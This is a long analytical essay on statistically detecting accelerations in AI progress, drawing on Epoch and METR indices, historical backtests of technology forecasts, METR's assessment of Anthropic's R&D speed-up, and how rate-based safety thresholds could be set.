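Epoch AI describes the 2024 break in its index as consistent with the one in METR's time horizons, but the two series share several possible sources of error. They cover many of the same models and use the same release dates, so the long wait after GPT-4 affects both. Both lean towards coding and mathematics. As described earlier, both also changed their mix of tests at about the point where the faster trend begins, so one kind of measurement artefact could explain both breaks.

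Suppose, for illustration, that each of two series shows a break 80% of the time if progress has sped up and 5% of the time if it hasn't. If their errors are independent, each break multiplies the odds of a real acceleration by 16. Now add a 10% chance of an artefact that produces a break in both series whether or not progress has sped up. The first break then multiplies the odds by 5.7 and the second by only 1.2. If the chance of an artefact is 1%, the second break multiplies the odds by 3.8. Checking for the artefact would therefore be more useful than adding another similar index.

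The agreement between the two series still has some value because they measure difficulty in different ways, so a mistake in one procedure need not affect the other. As a reader commented on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, a model raises its ECI by making progress on several benchmarks that other models find difficult, but raises its time horizon by succeeding more consistently at longer coding tasks. Finding a break in the second series makes it less likely that a faulty benchmark or a bad fit explains the break in the first. It does little to rule out an artefact that affects both, or a speed-up limited to mathematics and programming.

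The same caution applies to Epoch AI's finding that three of its four measures sped up. If four independent tests each had a 5% false-alarm rate, three or more would give false alarms only about once in 2,000 times. If the three were perfectly correlated, they would all give false alarms together about once in 20 times.

A more independent indicator would use the same tasks before and after the suspected break, so that switching tests couldn't change the trend. The tasks would be ones that computers can't check automatically and that developers haven't trained their models for. For example, specialists could grade legal analysis or research plans without knowing which model wrote them. Old and new models' answers would be mixed together, so that a change in the graders' standards would affect both.

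Testing a new subject isn't enough to make a benchmark independent of the others. Zhu found that four benchmarks of professional or agentic work correlated with academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. WeirdML V2, the only measure in Epoch's comparison that showed no speed-up, partly fits the description. Its result supports the artefact explanation only slightly, because its early history is short. Revenue and usage have different errors from benchmarks, but they also respond to prices, marketing and how quickly customers adopt new tools.

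### Fixing the rules in advance

Corrections work only if the analyst counts every test, including those with uninteresting results. Publishing a plan beforehand makes the count easy to check. For example, the plan for Zhu's study of benchmark scores predicted that adjusting for release dates would lower the first factor's share of the variance by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points, and Zhu reported that the prediction was not met. If the study had counted each base model once, instead of counting every reasoning setting separately, the share would have fallen by 24.1 points and the prediction would have been met. Without a plan, readers could not have known which version came first.

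Zhu's plan for the study did not specify which prediction method would decide whether several factors outperformed a single index, so the conclusion depended on a choice made later. Zhu disclosed this and reported the results of both kinds of method.

For AI progress, a plan would list the indicators, the edition of each index, the scale, the rule for including models, the start date, the test, the threshold and the dates on which the analyst will check the data. It would also specify what the analyst will do if a benchmark reaches its ceiling or Epoch refits the index. The analyst could split the 5% unevenly, with 4% for the ECI and 1% for a set of expert-graded tasks, and the total chance of a false alarm would still be at most 5%.

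Such a plan allows a fair test only of data that arrive after analysts write it. The 2024 break can't count as a confirmed prediction, because anyone writing one now has already seen the chart.

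## How well have these methods worked on past technologies?

Simple extrapolation has forecast the costs of past technologies fairly well several years ahead, provided the forecaster attached wide enough error bars. Detecting a change of trend has been harder. Economists took three to five years to recognise lasting changes in US productivity growth. Most of this evidence comes from backtests, which check what a method would have shown at the time.

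### How a backtest works

A backtest, also called a hindcast, has four steps:

1. Pick a past date and hide all the data after it.
2. Fit the method to the remaining data, and record its forecast and whether it signals a change.
3. Move the date forward by one reading and repeat.
4. Compare the forecasts and alarms with what happened.

The analyst can then measure the forecast errors, the delay between each real change and the first alarm after it, and the number of false alarms.

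A fair backtest uses the data as first published, because later revisions contain information that nobody had at the time. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, collected successive editions of US productivity figures. In January 1997, the official estimate of growth in output per hour for 1996 was 0.7%. Two years later, it was 2.5%. A method tested on the later figures would seem to detect the acceleration sooner than it could have.

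Hindsight can also affect the choice of series. If analysts test a method only on series they know have broken, they can measure its delay but learn little about its false alarms. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, illustrated break tests on US labour productivity in durable-goods manufacturing, using data up to April 2001, when economists were already debating whether productivity had sped up. That is a reasonable way to teach a method, but estimating a false-alarm rate requires series chosen without regard to whether they broke.

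### Extrapolating the cost of a technology

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, backtested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They included every series they could find with at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data. The formulas included a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

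Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production of most of these technologies grew exponentially, and both laws predict the same path when it does. A formula that combined time and production fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining formulas, so the choice of formula mattered much less than how regular the technology's progress was.

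*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecast errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Agreement between their forecasts therefore adds little assurance that either is right.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so shocks never fade. The drift μ is the average yearly change, and the shocks have a standard deviation of K. To forecast τ years ahead, the analyst estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and adds τ times that estimate to the latest value. If the shocks are independent, the forecast error has a variance of

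K²·(τ + τ²/m)

The first term of the error variance comes from new shocks, which accumulate, and the second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which is repeated in every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back. For a forecast five years ahead from five years of data, half the error variance therefore comes from the error in the estimated drift.

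Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each from only five yearly changes. The forecasts overlap heavily, since a single 20-year series yields 105 of them, so Farmer and Lafond judged the results against simulations that repeated the whole exercise on artificial data. Errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as independent shocks would give. They concluded that neighbouring shocks are positively correlated, and added a parameter θ for this:

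variance = K²·[(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)·(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]/(1 + θ²)

A θ of 0.63 matched the errors well at horizons of up to 20 years. But that value was chosen to fit those errors, so the match is weaker evidence than a match on new data would be.

Their forecast for solar panels starts from 2013, when a panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. The 33 previous yearly changes gave a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the median forecast is 0.82·e^(−1.7), or 15 cents. The formula gives a variance of 1.07 and a standard deviation of 1.03, so the 95% interval runs from 2 cents to $1.13, a factor of about 7.6 either side of the median. This leaves a 5% chance that panels cost more in 2030 than in 2013. With independent shocks, the interval would run only from 3 to 67 cents.

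Trends in these data sometimes break, but not often or severely enough to make extrapolation useless. Farmer and Lafond found that using a longer history always improved forecasts, up to the 16 years they could test properly. If breaks were common, older data would be misleading and forecasts from a short history would be more accurate.

Their sample probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the full period. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Even so, progress at horizons beyond 11 years tended to be slower than they predicted. By contrast, the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test on six energy technologies in which every method predicted slower cost reductions than occurred.

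### Recognising changes in US productivity

The best evidence on detection delays comes from US labour productivity (output per hour of work). Its growth averaged close to 3% a year until 1973, then about 1.5% until the mid-1990s, when it returned to nearly 3%. Edge and colleagues compiled long-run growth forecasts from a survey of professional forecasters and from two government bodies, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), which published theirs each winter.

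| Year of forecast | CBO | CEA | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% |

The forecasts fell slightly just as growth was speeding up, and most of their rise came in 2000, about four years after the change. The slowdown of 1973 took even longer to recognize. The CEA cut its estimate from 2.8% to 2.4% in 1974, to 2.1% in 1977 and to 1.5% in 1979.

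Forecasters had little choice but to wait, because the figures available until 1998 showed no acceleration and the jump in 2000 followed a major revision of the national accounts. Edge and colleagues also found that a Kalman filter using the data available at the time closely reproduced the forecasters' revisions. Each year, the filter adjusted its trend estimate by 11.5% of that year's forecast error, so it would take almost six years to absorb half of a lasting change.

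Even in hindsight, the evidence for a break was not overwhelming. A test for a single break at an unknown date, run on data from 1948 to 2003, gave a p-value of about 10% for the usual measure of productivity, which leaves out farming, and about 1% for a measure that includes it. Better data at the time would have solved only part of the problem. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) report that perceived US productivity trends change mainly as new growth figures arrive, and less because old ones are revised.

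A model with more indicators might have been faster. In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, Kahn and Rich combined productivity with consumption and labour compensation, which should share its long-run trend. In their model, trend growth switches between a fast rate of 2.9% and a slow rate of 1.3%, and the model estimates the probability of each. In hindsight, it dates the switch to fast growth to 1997. Using only the data available in August 1998, the estimated probability of fast growth had clearly risen, and a year later the estimates nearly matched those made in hindsight. Most economists accepted the change only during the 2001 recession, when productivity held up.

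However, Kahn and Rich built their model after the speed-up, so only the data in the backtest were free of hindsight. The detection delay also depends on the version of the model. In *Tracking the New Economy* (January 2003), Kahn and Rich claimed detection within two years and found that productivity data alone were not enough. The abstract of a later version, *Tracking the new economy* (2003), claims detection within one quarter.

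The choice of extra indicators matters too. When Kahn and Rich added share prices, the estimated probabilities became more erratic, even in hindsight.

The model also produced what Kahn and Rich call a "false alarm". From mid-2005, weak growth in labour compensation raised the model's probability of a return to slow productivity growth. Statisticians later revised compensation upwards, and by late 2006 the probability was below 5%. But economists now generally date a lasting slowdown in US productivity to around 2005, so the alarm may have been right.

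### DNA sequencing and processor speeds

Some breaks are large enough to detect easily. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell by about a third a year from 2001 to 2007. It then more than halved between October 2007 and January 2008, and dropped from about $7 million to about $340,000 in the year to October 2008. Any reasonable statistical monitor would have detected the break by January 2008, but it would have been unnecessary because the institute's laboratories had just switched to a new generation of sequencing machines.

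An analyst in 2010 had no statistical way to tell whether the faster rate would last. The cost fell to about $8,000 in late 2011, but over the next four years the decline slowed back to about a third a year. The period of faster decline therefore looks more like a level shift spread over four years than a permanent acceleration.

A forecasting method that doesn't allow for breaks treats a sudden change in trend as noise. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the log cost of DNA sequencing has an average drift of −0.84 a year, and its yearly changes have a standard deviation (K) of 0.83, by far the largest in the sample. The implied 95% range for a single year runs from a fall in cost of about 92% to more than a doubling. A range that wide would be hard to prove wrong, but it gives little guidance.

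Growth in processor clock speeds slowed abruptly in the early 2000s. Intel's fastest desktop chips went from 1 gigahertz in March 2000 to 3.06 in November 2002, doubling every 20 months. At that pace they would have passed 7 gigahertz by November 2004, but the fastest then ran at 3.8. Intel had abandoned its planned 4-gigahertz chip a month earlier. The programmer Herb Sutter dated the slowdown to the beginning of 2003 in an essay published in early 2005, so wide recognition took about two years.

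The number of transistors on a chip showed no such break. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a test that fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts from the next four years fell within the prediction intervals. Chipmakers kept adding transistors after clock speeds stalled, so whether chip progress had slowed depended on the measure.

Both cases are famous because the trend broke, so neither can supply a false-alarm rate.

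### Backtests on AI

AI forecasts have a much shorter record. Ho and colleagues' extrapolation from September 2024 fell short once reasoning models arrived, but it tests only one date, which they picked because it was unfavourable. Epoch AI later compared eight curves at successive cutoff dates, which gives a fairer estimate of typical errors.

METR's original time-horizon paper, published in March 2025, estimated that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months since 2024. Starting from o1's 39 minutes in December 2024, the seven-month rate predicts a horizon of 2.6 hours for February 2026, and the four-month rate predicts 7.4 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, reached about 8 hours after adjustment to the older task suite. The four-month rate was much closer, even though it was based on only six models. This is only one trial, but its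 result is the opposite of Farmer and Lafond's finding that longer histories forecast better, as one would expect if the trend really had changed in 2024.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran a more systematic backtest in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, using 38 language models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four equal groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups.

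Some of the methods predicted benchmark scores directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, then converted it into a benchmark score with an S-curve. That measure was either the first principal component of benchmark scores or an Elo rating based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The table gives the typical error for frontier models, in percentage points.

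| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release dates worked better than compute when the method used an intermediate measure. This ranking is uncertain because the backtest has only three test periods, with few frontier models in each. The backtest measured forecast errors and did not test for breaks, so it doesn't show how long it takes to detect one.

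Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They predicted that by January 2026 models would solve 54% with simple supporting software and 87% with the best available. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the highest scores at the time. The 87% forecast was about six points too high, which is within the typical error in the backtest. They had warned that the forecast might be too conservative.

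A change in testing method could also easily look like acceleration. In their data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with their simple software and 62% with the best public software. A series that switched from one to the other would jump by about 29 points without any change in the model.

### How far the record applies to AI

The historical delays range from less than three months for DNA sequencing to five years or more for the productivity slowdown. Much of that range reflects how large each change was compared with the noise. In US productivity, the changes in trend were about as large as the standard deviation of a single year's growth. For a change of that size, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about six years of independent yearly figures to reach 80% power, even if the analyst knows the old rate and the date of the change. The earlier calculation for Epoch's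 index, which also assumed permanent shocks, gave 1.7 years for a rise from 8 to 15 points a year. The productivity record therefore overstates how long it would take to detect a doubling in the rate of AI progress, but a 25% rise would be about as hard to detect as the productivity changes were.

In other respects, the record overstates how well these methods would work on AI, because AI series are much shorter and benchmarks lack fixed definitions. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks, so error bars based on slowly improving products such as chemicals would be too narrow for AI.

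The historical estimates of drift and noise also assume that the process stays broadly the same. If AI systems take over a growing share of AI research, progress could speed up further progress more than it did for solar panels or polyethylene. Past error rates would then understate the chance of a break. Direct evidence about causes, such as the laboratories' switch to new sequencing machines, may give earlier warning than the scores, though it can't show how long the faster rate will last.

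## Did Anthropic's progress speed up again in late 2025?

Anthropic's models have probably improved faster since late 2025 than before. METR puts the slope ratio at 1.9 on Anthropic's own index. The public models' scores alone could reflect a single jump in spring 2026. The case for a lasting rise in the rate depends mainly on unreleased models, whose scores outsiders can't check.

### The slope ratio in Anthropic's system cards

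Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, with each major model. Its 2026 cards track progress on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which can include unreleased models. Anthropic fits a straight line only to its own record-setting models and compares the slope of the newer records with that of the older ones.

The line up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is fitted to eight models and rises 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in the spring, scored about 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only 1.0 point above the line, which Anthropic described as within the error bars of the trend. It scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it did not change the slope ratio.

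Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the forecast, a larger gap than ordinary scatter would usually produce. If scores vary around the line with a standard deviation of 2 points, a forecast one step beyond eight evenly spaced models has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so Mythos Preview was 2.3 standard errors above the forecast. On a steady trend, a model would land that high about 1% of the time, or 3% if the analyst has to estimate the scatter from the same eight models.

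One model can't determine a new slope, however. If Mythos Preview lies exactly on a new, steeper line that starts from the old one, the slope ratio depends on when the new line began:

| Assumed breakpoint | Time until Mythos Preview | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6 months | 1.9 |
| January 2026 | 3 months | 2.7 |
| February 2026 | 2 months | 3.6 |

The result also depends on counting only records. A line that starts in October 2025 and includes both Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview gives a ratio of about 1.5.

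Estimates published since then have gone up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi cites a speed-up of at least 1.5x from the Claude Opus 5.5 system card and about 1.7x from the card for a Haiku model. Adding the latest unreleased models raised the figure to about 1.9x. The estimates share most of their data, so they don't independently confirm one another.

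### METR's assessment

The figure of 1.9 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

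METR placed the breakpoint in October 2025 and gave the slope ratio a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. That baseline period begins around the time of the industry-wide break, so the estimate measures a second speed-up, beyond any Anthropic gained from the first.

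The interval extends 0.9 above the estimate but only 0.4 below it. Dividing the old rate by the new one instead gives an estimate of 0.53 and an almost symmetrical interval of 0.36 to 0.67. Error in the old rate, the denominator of the original ratio, would produce this asymmetry, so most of the uncertainty may lie there. If so, more data from 2026 would do little to narrow the interval.

An interval calculated for a fixed breakpoint is too narrow if someone chose the date after looking at the chart. If errors in the scores are temporary, the choice of date probably would not overturn the result here. In that case, the estimate is more than four standard errors above no change, judging by the lower half of the interval, and searching for a date raises the threshold only to between two and three standard errors.

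The evidence is weaker if shocks to progress persist. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 2 points a quarter, as in the earlier example of a monitor. Growing at 1.9 times the old rate for a year adds 12 points, which is 2.4 standard errors after allowing for uncertainty in the baseline. That is enough to detect a break at a date fixed in advance, but not at one found by searching, which needs about 2.9.

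Other choices affect the estimate more than the date does. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case 1.9 is too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case comparing their scores could be misleading. These explanations have opposite implications, so 1.4 can't simply replace 1.9.

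METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, gives further reasons for caution. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would inflate the ratio. If the old rate had been 17 points a year instead of 13.6, the same recent progress would give a ratio of 1.5. The AECI also concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

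The estimate may also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Members of the METR team disagreed with one another, though most of those on the project came to believe the rate was about 2x.

The estimate also depends heavily on the newest models' scores, which may be unreliable. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

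### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that the public must rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

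In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable argument for hiding training methods but a weaker one for hiding scores and dates, because a table of AECI values with standard errors would let outsiders repeat the slope calculation without learning how Anthropic built the models. McCandlish also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed.

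### A jump or a faster rate?

If Anthropic's progress only jumped once, at Mythos Preview, the company would stay a few months ahead of its old trend, but if its rate of progress doubled, that lead would grow by a year every year.

thezvi concedes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Opus 4.7 fits that account, since a rate 1.9 times the old one would have put it between 6 and 7 points above the old trend line.

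A jump can also produce a high slope ratio. Suppose scores rose by 5.8 points at Mythos Preview and then resumed their old pace. With seven models in the year to October 2026, two before the jump and five from the jump onwards, fitting a line that bends in October 2025 would give a slope ratio of about 1.5. That is the bottom of METR's interval, so the interval alone doesn't rule out a jump with no change in pace.

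The unreleased models provide a better test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. If progress made a single jump, all three should be about 5.8 points above the old trend line, whereas if it continued at 1.9 times the old rate, the last should be about 12 points above it. According to thezvi, a single jump cannot explain the data once the internal models are included.

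A jump followed by a smaller increase in the rate is harder to rule out. The next table uses three values for the overall ratio since October 2025 and assumes that 5.8 points of the gain came from a jump in April 2026. The last column gives the rate after that jump.

| Overall slope ratio | Points above the old line in October 2026 | Slope ratio after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| 1.9 | 12.2 | 1.9 |
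| 2.8 | 24.5 | 3.7 |

At METR's central estimate, allowing for a jump makes no difference, because Mythos Preview lies almost exactly on the steeper line. At the lower end of the interval, the jump explains nearly all of the speed-up. The rate since the spring is therefore much less certain than the average rate since October 2025, although the rate since the spring matters more for a forecast.

The three internal models may also provide less evidence than three independent models would. Anthropic finished them within a few months of one another, so they probably share methods and perhaps much of their training. If one improvement raised all three, the series would contain two jumps, one at Mythos Preview and one at Model 2. Two jumps in a year look like a steeper line, and only later models could show whether jumps continue at that pace.

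The way analysts date models could also cause errors. They usually date a public model by its release, but they can date an unreleased one only by an internal event, such as the end of training. If release normally follows training by three months, mixing the two puts an unreleased model 3.4 points above the old line even when progress is steady. With the seven models in the earlier example, that alone would raise the slope ratio to about 1.2. Dating every model by the end of training would remove the problem.

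The Opus family alone, however, showed little sign of a speed-up by spring 2026, because Claude Opus 4.7 was close to the trend. A new family that starts at a higher level can raise the company's record once, even if every family keeps improving at its old pace. AECI scores for the later Opus models would test this, because Opus 5.5 should be far above the old trend line if the rate has doubled. But a family is a short series, and Anthropic decides which models belong to it.

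Alternatively, OpenAI and Anthropic may each have sped up once, at different times. Epoch's frontier since September 2024 mostly reflects OpenAI's models, and it shows no sign of a second break. If Anthropic adopted reasoning methods later or used them less well at first, its speed-up in late 2025 could be the same one OpenAI had earlier. The ratio of 1.4 with all developers included is compatible with some catching up, but it still leaves an increase to explain.

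Combining data from several companies can also create an apparent acceleration that none of them experienced. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share increased. A frontier series can also appear to accelerate when a faster-improving company overtakes a slower one.

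Epoch AI compared reasoning models with others using a statistical model that allows both a level shift and a change of slope. Fitting such a model to the AECI, along with one that allows only a level shift and one that allows only a change of slope, would address the dispute more directly than a single slope ratio. The best way to compare the three would be to test how well each predicts the next internal model's AECI score.

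### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

The slope ratio of 1.9 doesn't show why scores are rising faster. METR separately judges that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. That estimate is based on interviews, surveys and internal records, so it could be wrong even if the slope ratio is right.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, which removes one obvious alternative to AI as the cause. But it thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when its faster trend begins. If those causes persist and AI's contribution has grown since, the rate should have risen further during 2026, and a trend line with only one bend would not show that second rise. If the rate did not rise further, the earlier causes must have faded as AI replaced them.

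Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than appear in the scores. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Such a gain could be consistent with progress only doubling if AI helps with just part of the work. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the overall pace would double.

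But self-reports are weak evidence of the size of the effect. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. In its November assessment, METR also described the newer surveys as difficult to interpret.

### Turning a rate into a rule

Some AI companies set thresholds for AI research in advance, and crossing one triggers further scrutiny or safeguards. A threshold based on the rate of progress has to specify a measure, a baseline period, a multiple of the baseline, and how certain the company must be that it has crossed the threshold.

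The size of the speedup can depend on the baseline. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report compared the speed of the company's research with what it would have been without AI. A slope ratio instead compares current progress with past progress. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the slope ratio is 2, but Anthropic would still be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. AI would therefore be multiplying its pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

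A yes-or-no answer can also mean little when the estimate is close to the threshold. In the public report, Anthropic put the overall speed-up from AI at less than 2x. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

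Treating METR's interval for the slope ratio as a probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true ratio exceeds 2. An early warning threshold is meant to prompt action before the danger is certain, so it should trigger action unless the company is 95% sure that the ratio is below 2. Under that rule the company would have acted already, whereas it would not act if it first had to be 95% sure that the ratio exceeds 2.

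In September, the outside reviewer METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and asked whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research, but it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic appears to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

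*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a common rule that outsiders could audit. The auditor quantifies progress, sets a baseline trend, and then tests whether a new model breaks that trend. The proposal uses expected harm to set thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but not for automated research, because faster research could worsen many risks rather than cause harm through a single path.

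Keeping the baseline fixed matters because a moving baseline rises after a speed-up and hides it. Suppose progress ran at 13.6 points a year until October 2025 and 25.8 afterwards. The ratio of the current rate to the average of the previous two years would be 1.3 in October 2026 and 1.0 a year later, although progress had not slowed. The ratio to the fixed baseline would stay at 1.9. But errors in a fixed baseline are permanent, so an unusually slow early period would inflate every later ratio. Auditors would also have to recalculate the baseline whenever new benchmark results changed the old scores.

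How early the rule gives warning depends on the multiple of the baseline rate it requires. The proposal requires five times the baseline rate over at least three months. If Claude Opus 4.5 was on the old trend line, Anthropic's progress from that model to Mythos Preview ran at about twice the baseline. To reach five times the baseline in three months, a new model would have to score 13.6 points above the old trend, more than double Mythos Preview's lead over it. Such a threshold would rarely raise a false alarm, but a company could double its rate of progress and never reach it.
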